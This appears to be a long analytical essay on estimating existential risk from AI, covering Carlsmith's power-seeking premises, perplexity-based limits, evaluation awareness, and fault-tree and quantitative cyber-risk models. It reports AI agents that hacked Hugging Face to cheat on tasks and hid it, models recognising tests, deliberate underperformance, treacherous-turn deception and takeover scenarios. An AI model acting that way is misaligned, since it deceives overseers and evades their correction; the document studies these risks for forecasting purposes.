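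Real events of this kind are more convincing than arguments. The Hugging Face attack made it hard to doubt that AI agents would escape, coordinate and hide their conduct without anyone asking them to. But a single case can't show how often this happens unless we also know how many similar agents ran without trouble. Anthropic's disclosure covers only attempts that the company noticed on its own models, and an attempt at such research is far from a working weapon.

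The number of incidents on record is the product of several unknowns:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share traced to AI × share made public

If companies noticed half of all incidents, traced half of those and published half of what they traced, the public would hear of one incident in eight. If they then began to publish everything they traced, the number of public incidents would double without any change in how AI systems behave. A run of disclosures like that of 2026 could therefore reflect worse behaviour, better monitoring or more openness. Workshop participants worried that developers publicise their successes and not their failures. Concealment makes the bias worse, because the incidents that AI systems hide best are the least likely to be recorded.

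Tracing harm to AI is difficult even when the harm itself is known. The public lists of software vulnerabilities that security teams rely on usually don't record whether AI helped, even when another source confirms it. Other records note an incident but omit which tools or abilities the AI system used. Sources also disagree widely about the damage, so an analyst checking a risk model against past events may not know which figure the model should have predicted.

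Jackson and colleagues also expect that as AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will be harder to measure how much it adds to the danger of cyberattacks. Measuring this requires knowing how well attackers do without AI, and attackers who don't use it are becoming rare. The comparison may soon be possible only in "uplift studies", experiments that measure how much better recruited participants perform a task when they have access to a model.

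Extrapolating from small incidents to extinction is even more doubtful. Freitas-Groff estimated how often critical AI incidents occur, fitted several statistical distributions to their severity, and used these to estimate the chance of an incident that kills eight billion people. The estimates ranged from zero to 0.1%, and Freitas-Groff calls the fit tenuous. Every data point is far from extinction, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which distribution is assumed.

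Perfect records of the harm so far would still leave six large unknowns.

### Ability beyond the human range

Time horizons and exams measure AI against people, and they stop working when no person can do the task or mark the answer. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure without that limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens,

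log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave each a quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, to 0.91 for GPT-4. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that the company saw what it calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

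Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Perplexity reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives two examples. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining score but rated 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but rated 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warned that developers could shift the number by changing how they train or test, and that a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

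Ivanov's study of 19 open reasoning models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives some idea of how much progress perplexity doesn't capture. It found that among models with equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same held for the leading companies, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows what a given score means until a model reaches it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Developers could test whether such predictions are possible by scoring their models on the same hidden text and publishing, before each training run, what they expect the new model to be able to do. Several correct predictions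 in a row would justify some trust in the measure beyond the human range. For now, the companies' scores can't be compared directly, because each company uses its own code as the test text.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems can improve their successors, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence could be short, leaving little time to notice mistakes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, and Newsroom America describes its finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were very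 unsure how to combine it.

An experiment that anyone could repeat gives a cleaner but narrower answer. In the pilot that METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes, researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using one of two Claude models that METR assigned at random. With the newer model they needed about 4.4 hours to match what the older one had allowed in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison is between two AI models and not between AI and no AI. It also covers a single task whose result a stopwatch can check. If the same gain applied to half of all research work and the other half went no faster, research as a whole would speed up by

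1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.8) ≈ 1.3 times

OpenAI attributes its recent acceleration mainly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only partly to automation. But Pachocki thinks AI could trigger a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

Larger trials could include a group working without AI, and could test tasks that models have done badly, such as choosing what to study next. Regular figures from inside the companies would help at least as much. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If progress kept accelerating at several companies while their computing power and staff stayed level, automation would be the most likely explanation.

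### Whether alignment training carries over

Developers train models to behave well in situations they can construct. They have never constructed the situation that matters most for existential risk, in which an AI system could actually take control and keep it. Kaplan cites uncertainty about alignment as a reason to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. The Hugging Face attack shows that training can fail when agents meet a tempting shortcut, but it cannot be used to estimate how often training fails or to predict whether more capable models will do better or worse.

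Researchers could learn more by leaving whole kinds of situation out of a model's training, testing the model on them, and repeating this with each new generation of models. It would be real evidence of safety if failures stayed rare however unfamiliar the situation became. If failures became more common as situations grew less like the training examples, good behaviour in ordinary use would be only weak evidence of safety. Neither result would be conclusive, because nobody can safely give a model a real chance to seize power, and a simulated chance is informative only if the model believes it is real.

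### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. A thousand tests would then turn up one failure instead of ten, and the developer would think the model ten times safer than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) confirm in *EvalDetectBench* that the leading models often recognise tests, and Pachocki expects them to get better at it.

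A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence on whether it does is less settled. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 open models, designed partly to distinguish awareness of a test from a reaction to its format. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness was measured.

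The most direct check would compare how often the same model misbehaves in tests and in monitored real use, on matched tasks. *EvalDetectBench* offers a partial substitute. It includes records of both tests and ordinary use, and measures how easily models can tell a given test from real use. Assessors could give more weight to results from tests that models fail to recognize, though later models may recognize them.

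### How governments and firms will respond

Any forecast of catastrophe includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for deliberately slowing the improvement of the best models, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Martin calls their position a prisoner's dilemma, in which no company wants to slow down without assurance that its rivals will too. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Governments also have a reason to hesitate, because investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027.

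The companies have since agreed, under a White House accord, to develop safety standards. Pachocki wants them to go further and commit to shared limits that no company crosses until it can understand and monitor its models to a stated standard. Such promises are easy to make before they constrain anyone. Forecasters would learn far more about the response to expect if a company halted a promising training run at an agreed limit, with a competitor close behind, than they would from another joint statement. The same is true if a government enforced a limit against a company it regarded as a national asset.

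### What nobody has thought of

According to Kanchwala, Pachocki expects new abilities to appear as log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but cannot say which ones and concedes that the company may have no tests for them. Risk models have the same gap because they cover only the scenarios their builders imagined. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. Assessors have no agreed criterion for when a list of scenarios is long enough. If they present the sum of the listed risks as the total, they in effect assign zero probability to everything else.

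Statisticians can estimate how much a list is missing. If an ecologist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 in 100. Incident researchers could apply the same rule to kinds of AI failure if they wrote down their categories in advance. A fall in the share of failures without precedent would suggest that the lists were becoming more complete. But the rule works only if the next case comes from the same population as the earlier ones, which may not be true of a new generation of AI models. It also cannot count a kind of disaster that has no smaller incidents to record.

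## Breaking the path to catastrophe into steps

Most evidence about AI bears on only part of the way to a catastrophe, so assessors often divide the path into steps, estimate each one separately and multiply the results. For three steps the rule is

*P*(A and B and C) = *P*(A) × *P*(B, given A) × *P*(C, given A and B)

Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps, and ignoring those conditions can make the answer badly wrong. In the reactor example, multiplying 1% by 1% for two backup generators works only if their failures are independent. If half of each generator's failures come from floods that disable both, the second fails at least half the time the first does, and both fail about once in 200 attempts, which is fifty times the rate found by multiplying.

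### Carlsmith's six premises

A leading chain of this kind for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The chain concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and understand reasonably well how gaining and keeping power would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

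The worry about such systems rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any objective. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both do better with more computers and with nobody able to switch them off. If their objectives differ from ours, they would have a reason to resist us.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
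|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
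| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for similar scenarios that do not quite fit the premises. He asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly. Using low and high figures for each premise gave him answers from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Small changes to the premises compound when the figures are multiplied. Raising each of the first five by a tenth (from 40% to 44%, for instance) would lift the total from 5.1% to 8.3%.

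In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe to more than 10%. He explains in a later essay that his earlier numbers, a 65% chance of APS systems and a 5% chance of catastrophe, implied he was about 92% confident that humanity would be all right if the systems were built. When he imagined facing billions of machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more scared than an 8% chance of catastrophe would warrant.

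This is an odd reason to change a forecast, since an imagined fear is not new evidence. Someone with a phobia of flying should not raise their estimate of the chance of a crash because they know they will panic on the plane. Carlsmith considers this objection, but on the whole he trusts his future self, who will have seen more. He also admits that the change looks bad by Bayesian standards, under which nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their own probability will ever double. His more than doubled soon after publication, and he concludes that he may have been wrong the first time. The revision is best read as a useful consistency check on whether the later figures make sense once the first premise has come true.

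### Whether people will build such systems

Carlsmith based his 65% for the first premise on his own forecast of AI progress. He did not defend the figure in the paper, and he invited readers to substitute their own forecasts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points to critics who doubt that anyone can build machines powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. Others have doubted that AI could have motives at all. Gowers's main argument in January 2025 was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, though he now counts his arguments from that period among those that make people who have studied the subject roll their eyes. Much of this dispute does not affect the premise, which requires only that a system plans towards objectives, just as a chess program can beat its opponent without wanting to win.

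The second premise fails if planning isn't very useful. Companies might do most work with collections of specialised systems, none of which pursues a goal across the whole task. Carlsmith gave most of his remaining 20% to this possibility, partly because he doubted his ability to judge which tasks need a planner.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks there is much less room for doubt. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that any system able to design a machine that does a particular real-world job must already be directing its thought at consequences, which he regards as planning. Carlsmith replies that evolution produced squirrels that hide nuts for the winter without giving them a general ability to prepare for winter, so skill at one complicated task may not bring the kind of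 planning that makes power attractive.

### Whether the systems will seek power

Thorstad himself disputes that instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. He grants that power would help with many goals, but denies that agents will therefore pursue it by any means. Money would help him with many goals too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He says defenders of the argument must show that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, though very few humans want that much.

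One common argument is that developers may give AI the wrong goals by accident. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and induces tumours in everyone to speed up its medical trials. Real cases are much less severe. A system rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to treat the keys as the goal and kept collecting them while ignoring the chests.

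Thorstad objects that these examples involve simple systems, whereas language models understand instructions and morality rather well. When he gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer quickly and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused for the right moral reasons. He also points out that some misalignment is harmless, such as a system putting slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

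The green tea example is a good reason not to assume that every misaligned system would try to seize power. The GPT-4o conversation is weaker evidence, because a system can give the right answer without acting on it, just as embezzlers can usually explain why embezzlement is wrong. Thorstad also asks his opponents to show that a wide range of agents would seek power, while Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems do. His criticism still matters, because anyone who expects only a few unusual systems to seek power needs some other reason to expect it.

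Carlsmith thought the third premise was more likely false than true. Developers might remove most power-seeking by training hard against it, and ordinary tests should reveal many problems before release unless a system successfully pretended to be harmless. He considered such pretence a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be watching for.

His main reason for doubting the fourth premise was that smaller accidents would come first and make people more careful. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage done by Hurricane Katrina, and companies have strong reasons to avoid mistakes of that size. But if the third premise is true, dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, and the least responsible companies may deploy them and pressure the rest to follow.

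### Whether humanity would lose control

An AI failure could cause a trillion dollars of damage and still fall far short of humanity losing control of the world. In Carlsmith's view, a frightening failure could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how much other people will do to prevent a disaster they have been warned about. For example, someone who is told that a disaster will happen unless people act may forget the condition and remember only the disaster.

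These corrections could also fail. Safe methods may cost more than risky ones, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage. A system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release and seek power only when another crisis has weakened the people who could stop it. Soares expects the decisive step to be much faster. He argues that a system able to design nanomachines could use them to kill everyone at once. In his view, the main obstacle is intelligence, because a system with only an internet connection can already earn money and hire people to do physical work. Carlsmith finds such scenarios much harder to construct without nanotechnology, biotechnology or nearly unlimited hacking ability, so a large part of their disagreement is about how fast and easy a takeover would be.

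The last premise is mostly about values. Some philosophers hold that failing to create future people harms nobody, and others think our machine successors might be wiser than we are. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone would lead AI to good values. A program built to lose at chess, for example, does not start playing to win as it becomes more intelligent. He accepts that sharing power with AI might one day be right, but wants humanity to choose it knowingly. The premise covers only disempowerment that nobody chose.

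### When multiplication misleads

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance of passing each one, which comes to about 2% overall. Yudkowsky wrote *the multiple stage fallacy* after Trump had passed the first four. By Silver's method the chance should then have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

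Yudkowsky blames three errors for results like this. The first is failing to condition each step on the earlier ones. If Trump has survived four stages, he is probably a stronger candidate than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the remaining stages should be higher. People find it hard to revise their beliefs this far for a success they have only imagined. The second is ignoring other routes to the same outcome. The third is habitually giving moderate probabilities. If the true chance at each of six steps is 90%, the product is 53%, but a cautious forecaster who writes 75% each time gets 18%. A sceptic can lower the product further by adding steps.

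Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that all his probabilities were conditional and that the method is probably a good one in general. He agrees that people can misuse it, but wants to see more examples of how well it works before anyone calls it a fallacy.

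A comment on Yudkowsky's post shows why calling the probabilities conditional may not be enough. Kaufman gave about a 3% chance that everything needed to freeze a person and keep them frozen would go well. If it did, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Kaufman's list had around 30 steps, and most people cannot revise the probability of each one in light of all the earlier ones.

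Carlsmith knew of these problems and, as a partial check, rewrote his argument with three premises. He put them at 65%, 35% and 20% and again got about 5%, although by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about AI and the world's response to it, and little of it can come from the number of steps.

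There is more than one reasonable way to divide the argument into steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats a system's awareness that it is an AI as a separate precondition, and replaces the awkward comparison in Carlsmith's third premise with the plainer claim that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals. A short list of premises is not automatically more reliable, because a premise that looks simple can contain several demanding conditions.

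Carlsmith's steps also omit some routes to catastrophe. Systems that do not meet the APS definition might seek power, and someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. If his figures for the listed steps are right, their product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. It does not cover catastrophes in which people misuse obedient AI.

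Soares would instead ask what has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires six successes, each 90% likely, the chance of catastrophe is 47%. This framing can lead to the opposite mistake, overestimating the risk. An assessor who lists 20 independent routes to catastrophe and cautiously gives each a 5% chance arrives at a 64% risk, and can raise it further by thinking of more. The framing also tends to leave out the possibility that people survive without any plan, as they have survived earlier dangers. Estimating the risk both ways and investigating any gap between the answers takes little effort and helps guard against both errors.

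### Ranges in place of single figures

An assessor who writes 40% for a premise may feel that 10% or 80% would be almost as reasonable. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* tries to capture this uncertainty by replacing each of Carlsmith's figures with a distribution, a range of possible probabilities with a weight on each. It bases the width of the ranges on answers from AI researchers whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review his paper. Their answers on when APS systems would be feasible were spread almost evenly from very unlikely to nearly certain, but most agreed that a takeover would be catastrophic.

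Widening the ranges around Carlsmith's figures lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%, but greater uncertainty does not make the world safer. A writer using the pseudonym Froolow had already found this drop in the median and presented it as a reduction in the estimated risk.

Suppose there are two steps, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%, and we have no idea which. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, the same as if we had put 50% on each step. A person deciding what to do about a single possible catastrophe should use the mean, because it includes the one case in four where the danger is very high. In the full model, the mean hardly changes as the ranges widen.

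The illusion becomes obvious when survival, rather than catastrophe, is broken into steps. If survival depends on two steps with the same uncertain probabilities, the median chance of survival is 9% and the median risk of catastrophe is 91%, so ignorance seems to make the world more dangerous.

The same caution applies to the reviewers' figures. Their median estimate of the risk was 9.15%, but in the distribution fitted to their answers, half of the simulated experts' estimates were below 1%. Very low individual answers probably contribute to this gap by widening the ranges. Thorstad, one of the reviewers, put the overall risk at one in five million, compared with Soares's 77%. The model also treats the six premises as independent, though its builders doubt that they are.

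The model belongs to a larger project called Modeling Transformative AI Risks, whose members map the hypotheses in the debate and the disagreements that connect them. They hope eventually to run several conflicting models side by side, treating each as one expert's opinion. Some of their confidence comes from a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where a shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan after decades of deadlock. That is encouraging, but those organisations were deciding what to do with platforms that already existed, while the AI project first has to work out what its terms mean. Its members have tried an exercise among themselves in which they sort cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices.

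Participants in a workshop on the model found several weaknesses in Carlsmith's argument. Some wanted to split the third premise into how likely developers are to build misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones. Even if alignment is hard, careful developers might have aligned systems to defend against misaligned ones. To estimate the probability of the fourth premise, an assessor therefore has to average over worlds with good AI defences, worlds where earlier accidents have led to strict controls, and worlds where a takeover comes without warning. The trillion-dollar threshold also fits some scenarios badly, because AI could gain power legally, through work that people willingly hand over, and do no visible damage until it was too late.

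### A fault tree for two experts

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses a different set of steps to find where two people disagree. Its model, ASI-PATH, is a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the events that would cause it. One branch leads to a superintelligence able to dominate the world. It requires that such an AI is possible (*P*₁), that someone creates an early version that improves itself (*P*₂), and that containment fails (*P*₃). The other branch leads to unsafe behaviour. It requires that humans fail to give the AI safe goals (*P*₄), that the AI fails to acquire them by itself (*P*₅), and that no other agent deters it (*P*₆). Catastrophe requires all six events, so its probability is the product of the six probabilities.

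The two people, Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, disagree on three of the steps. Bostrom fears a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system pretends to share human values until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks a moderately intelligent system would reveal its deception first, because lies quickly become hard to keep consistent. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". Goertzel is also more hopeful that AI can learn human values, and suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on values such as joy, growth and choice. Bostrom expects an AI system to protect whatever goals it already has.

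| Step | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails (*P*₃) | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals (*P*₄) | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals (*P*₅) | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Catastrophe, if the other three steps are certain | 51% | 10% | 25% (combined) |

Baum and colleagues inferred these numbers from Bostrom's and Goertzel's published arguments. They say they put little effort into this, and the weights reflect their own view of who is right. They set the other three probabilities to 100% for convenience, although they thought the creation of a self-improving AI was far from certain, so the totals are probably too high. The comparison between the two men is more informative than the totals. Their figures differ by a factor of about five. The largest single contributor to that difference is whether humans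 can give AI safe goals, where Bostrom's figure is 2.25 times Goertzel's, so a conversation between them might usefully start with that question.

The tree also shows how a precaution can lower one risk and raise another. Cutting an AI system off from the outside world makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also deprive the system of human contact from which it could learn good values. Bostrom favours strong isolation, while Goertzel prefers an open project. Which is safer depends on how much each approach changes the probability of each step, which a single probability of catastrophe would not show.

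### What the events of 2025 and 2026 changed

The first two premises are now much harder to doubt. AI agents carry out long tasks, OpenAI reports transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and companies compete to sell general-purpose systems that plan. Carlsmith's alternative, an economy that relies almost entirely on narrow tools, looks increasingly unlikely. Some doubt remains about AI's strategy and judgement, because even the leading models fell short of what Epoch AI expects of its staff.

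The evidence on the third and fourth premises is less one-sided. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face to cheat on their tasks and concealed it, they showed that an AI system can pursue a goal in ways its developer never intended, even if it can explain why it shouldn't. This makes GPT-4o's answers less reassuring than Thorstad takes them to be. Carlsmith's hope that ordinary tests would expose most problems also looks weaker, because models often recognise when they are being tested. But the agents were trying to get better results on a task, and nothing in the incident shows that they sought lasting control over people. The damage was also far below a trillion dollars.

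This evidence partly supports both Bostrom and Goertzel. The agents deceived people while still far from able to take over the world, though Goertzel had thought such deception unlikely to succeed. But they were also found out, as he predicted. In 2017 Baum and colleagues gave the sordid stumble 90% of the weight, partly because AI systems were then nowhere near able to outwit people with lies, a reason that no longer holds.

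The fifth premise has become slightly easier to doubt, because the leading companies responded to the year's events by calling for restraint and agreeing to develop safety standards. This is the sort of correction Carlsmith hoped for, though nobody yet knows whether the companies will maintain it when doing so means losing a lead. Events so far provide little evidence for or against the sixth premise.

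If we set the first two premises to 100% and keep Carlsmith's other figures from 2021, the risk is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 9.9%. This nearly doubles his estimate without changing his view of how dangerous the systems are. But keeping the other figures fixed is the first of Yudkowsky's errors. One reason Carlsmith gave for hope about the third premise was that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and much of that time is lost if APS systems arrive decades before 2070.

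## Building a quantitative risk model

Carlsmith's premises cover large questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether deployed AI systems will seek power. A quantitative risk model divides the path to harm further, until each number stands for something people could at least in principle count, such as how often someone attempts an attack, how often each stage succeeds and how much damage follows. A regulator can then compare the result, in units such as dollars a year, with a limit. Several groups have adapted this approach from nuclear engineering to AI, mainly to estimate the harm people could do by misusing present systems.

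### Fault trees and event trees

The analysts behind the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 combined fault trees with event trees. A fault tree, like ASI-PATH, works back from a failure, and logic gates join the possible causes. Under an AND gate every cause has to occur, and under an OR gate any one of them is enough. For two independent causes with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂,

AND: *P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂

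OR: *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling fails if a valve sticks or the pumps lose power, and the pumps lose power only if the grid and the backup generator both fail. Using invented figures, if the grid fails in 10% of emergencies and the generator in 5%, the pumps lose power in 0.5%. If the valve also sticks in 0.5%, cooling fails in about 1%. The tree also shows where an improvement would help. A second generator would prevent nearly all the power failures but wouldn't stop the valve from sticking, so cooling would still fail about half as often as before.

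An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the 1% from the fault tree gives one damaged core in 100,000 years. If the containment building then fails one time in ten, radioactive material escapes once in a million years.

In a model of AI misuse, the initiating event is usually a person deciding to attack, and the branches are the defences that person meets. Unlike a burst pipe, an attacker who meets a working defence can look for a way round it. The model will understate the risk unless it includes these other routes.

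### Six steps from a scenario to a sum of money

The most fully described adaptation comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the yearly harm from one kind of attack as

risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They begin by choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, they combine types of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, with types of target and methods of attack. This produces 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they keep those that are plausible, have happened before or seem likely to benefit most from AI, and add a few new ones. The selection favours familiar attacks. They defend this by saying that they are forecasting only the next 12 months.

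The second task is to divide each scenario into a chain of steps. Small steps are easier to estimate and easier to match with a test of AI ability. But if experts judge very small steps separately, each may imagine a different attack, and the product of their estimates may not describe any attack that could occur. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing once an expert can reasonably estimate a step.

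Third, they set a baseline by using past rates and case studies to estimate every number for attackers who make little or no use of AI. The table applies the method to an invented example in which criminal groups lock small companies' files and demand money.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 |
| **Attempts per year** | **200** | **300** |
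| Group gets into the network | 25% | 40% |
| Group takes control of the files | 40% | 50% |
| Company cannot recover without a loss | 20% | 20% |
| **Success rate** | **2%** | **4%** |
| **Damage per success** | **$5 million** | **$5 million** |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$20 million** | **$60 million** |

To fill in the right-hand column, the modellers need evidence of what AI can do, so in the fourth step they assign a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to each number that AI might change. They choose benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered and whose tasks they can rank by difficulty. Uplift studies with human participants would be more informative, but they cost more and go out of date with each new AI model.

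The fifth step turns test scores into probabilities. The modellers ask experts to imagine an AI model that reliably solves a certain task but usually fails at anything harder, and to estimate how often attackers with that model would complete a given step of an attack. Repeating the question for about five tasks produces a curve. When a developer releases a new model, anyone can use its score to read the probability off the curve without consulting the experts again. One risk model can take the experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models in their place.

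In the example, AI adds $40 million a year. More attempts alone would have added $10 million and a higher success rate alone $20 million. The remaining $10 million is added because the extra attempts also succeed more often. A defence that brought the success rate back to 2% would save $30 million, whereas one that brought attempts back to 200 would save $20 million. This kind of comparison is probably more useful than the total, because it can hold even if the $5 million estimate is wrong.

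The last stage is Monte Carlo simulation. Experts give ranges, so a computer draws one value from each range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The results show how likely the damage is to exceed any given sum. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each run from the same expert. If a run mixed experts, one expert's optimism about the second step would often offset another's pessimism about the first, and the results would look more certain than they are.

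The group applied the method to several types of cyberattack in a companion study, which Jackson and colleagues summarise in their workshop report. The group found that AI increased the risk across these types, in some by giving attackers new abilities and in others by letting them attack more often or by bringing in less skilled people.

The simulation captures uncertainty about average damage, but not the rare attack that is far worse than average. If the criminals in the example also had a 1% chance each year of setting off a $10 billion collapse, that would add $100 million to the expected damage, more than all the ordinary attacks together. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate total damage when such extremes are possible, and advise modelling them separately. They also leave out a standard allowance for unmodelled routes to success.

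### Why the numbers move together

Most current AI risk models treat their parameters, the numbers that go into them, as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so if experts have underestimated one ability, they have probably underestimated both.

Suppose the 300 attempts in the example are an average of two equally likely cases, 100 and 500, and the 4% success rate is an average of 2% and 6%. If the number of attempts and the success rate are independent, expected damage is still $60 million. But easier attacks attract more attempts. If 500 attempts always occur with the 6% rate and 100 with the 2% rate, damage is either $150 million or $10 million, and the average rises to $80 million. The chance of a year with $150 million in damage also doubles, from one in four to one in two. Murray and colleagues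 acknowledge that they don't measure this connection between the success rate and the number of attempts.

Measuring every connection quickly becomes impractical. With *n* parameters the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Hardly anyone has data on even one of them. Modellers can instead add a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, and let several steps depend on it. That requires estimates of the new connections, and if these are poor enough the extra detail makes the answer worse. The workshop report recommends keeping models small partly for this reason.

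Every parameter that depends on test scores will be too low if the testers failed to bring out the AI model's full ability, or if the model deliberately performed badly. Murray and colleagues expect that this shared cause of error would dominate every other parameter if they included it explicitly.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents such connections using nodes for uncertain quantities and arrows to show which quantities influence which. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using one to decide when an AI system has become too dangerous. AI companies' own thresholds often depend on vague words, such as "meaningful" help to an attacker, and treat danger as either present or absent. American aviation guidance is much more exact, requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than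 once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

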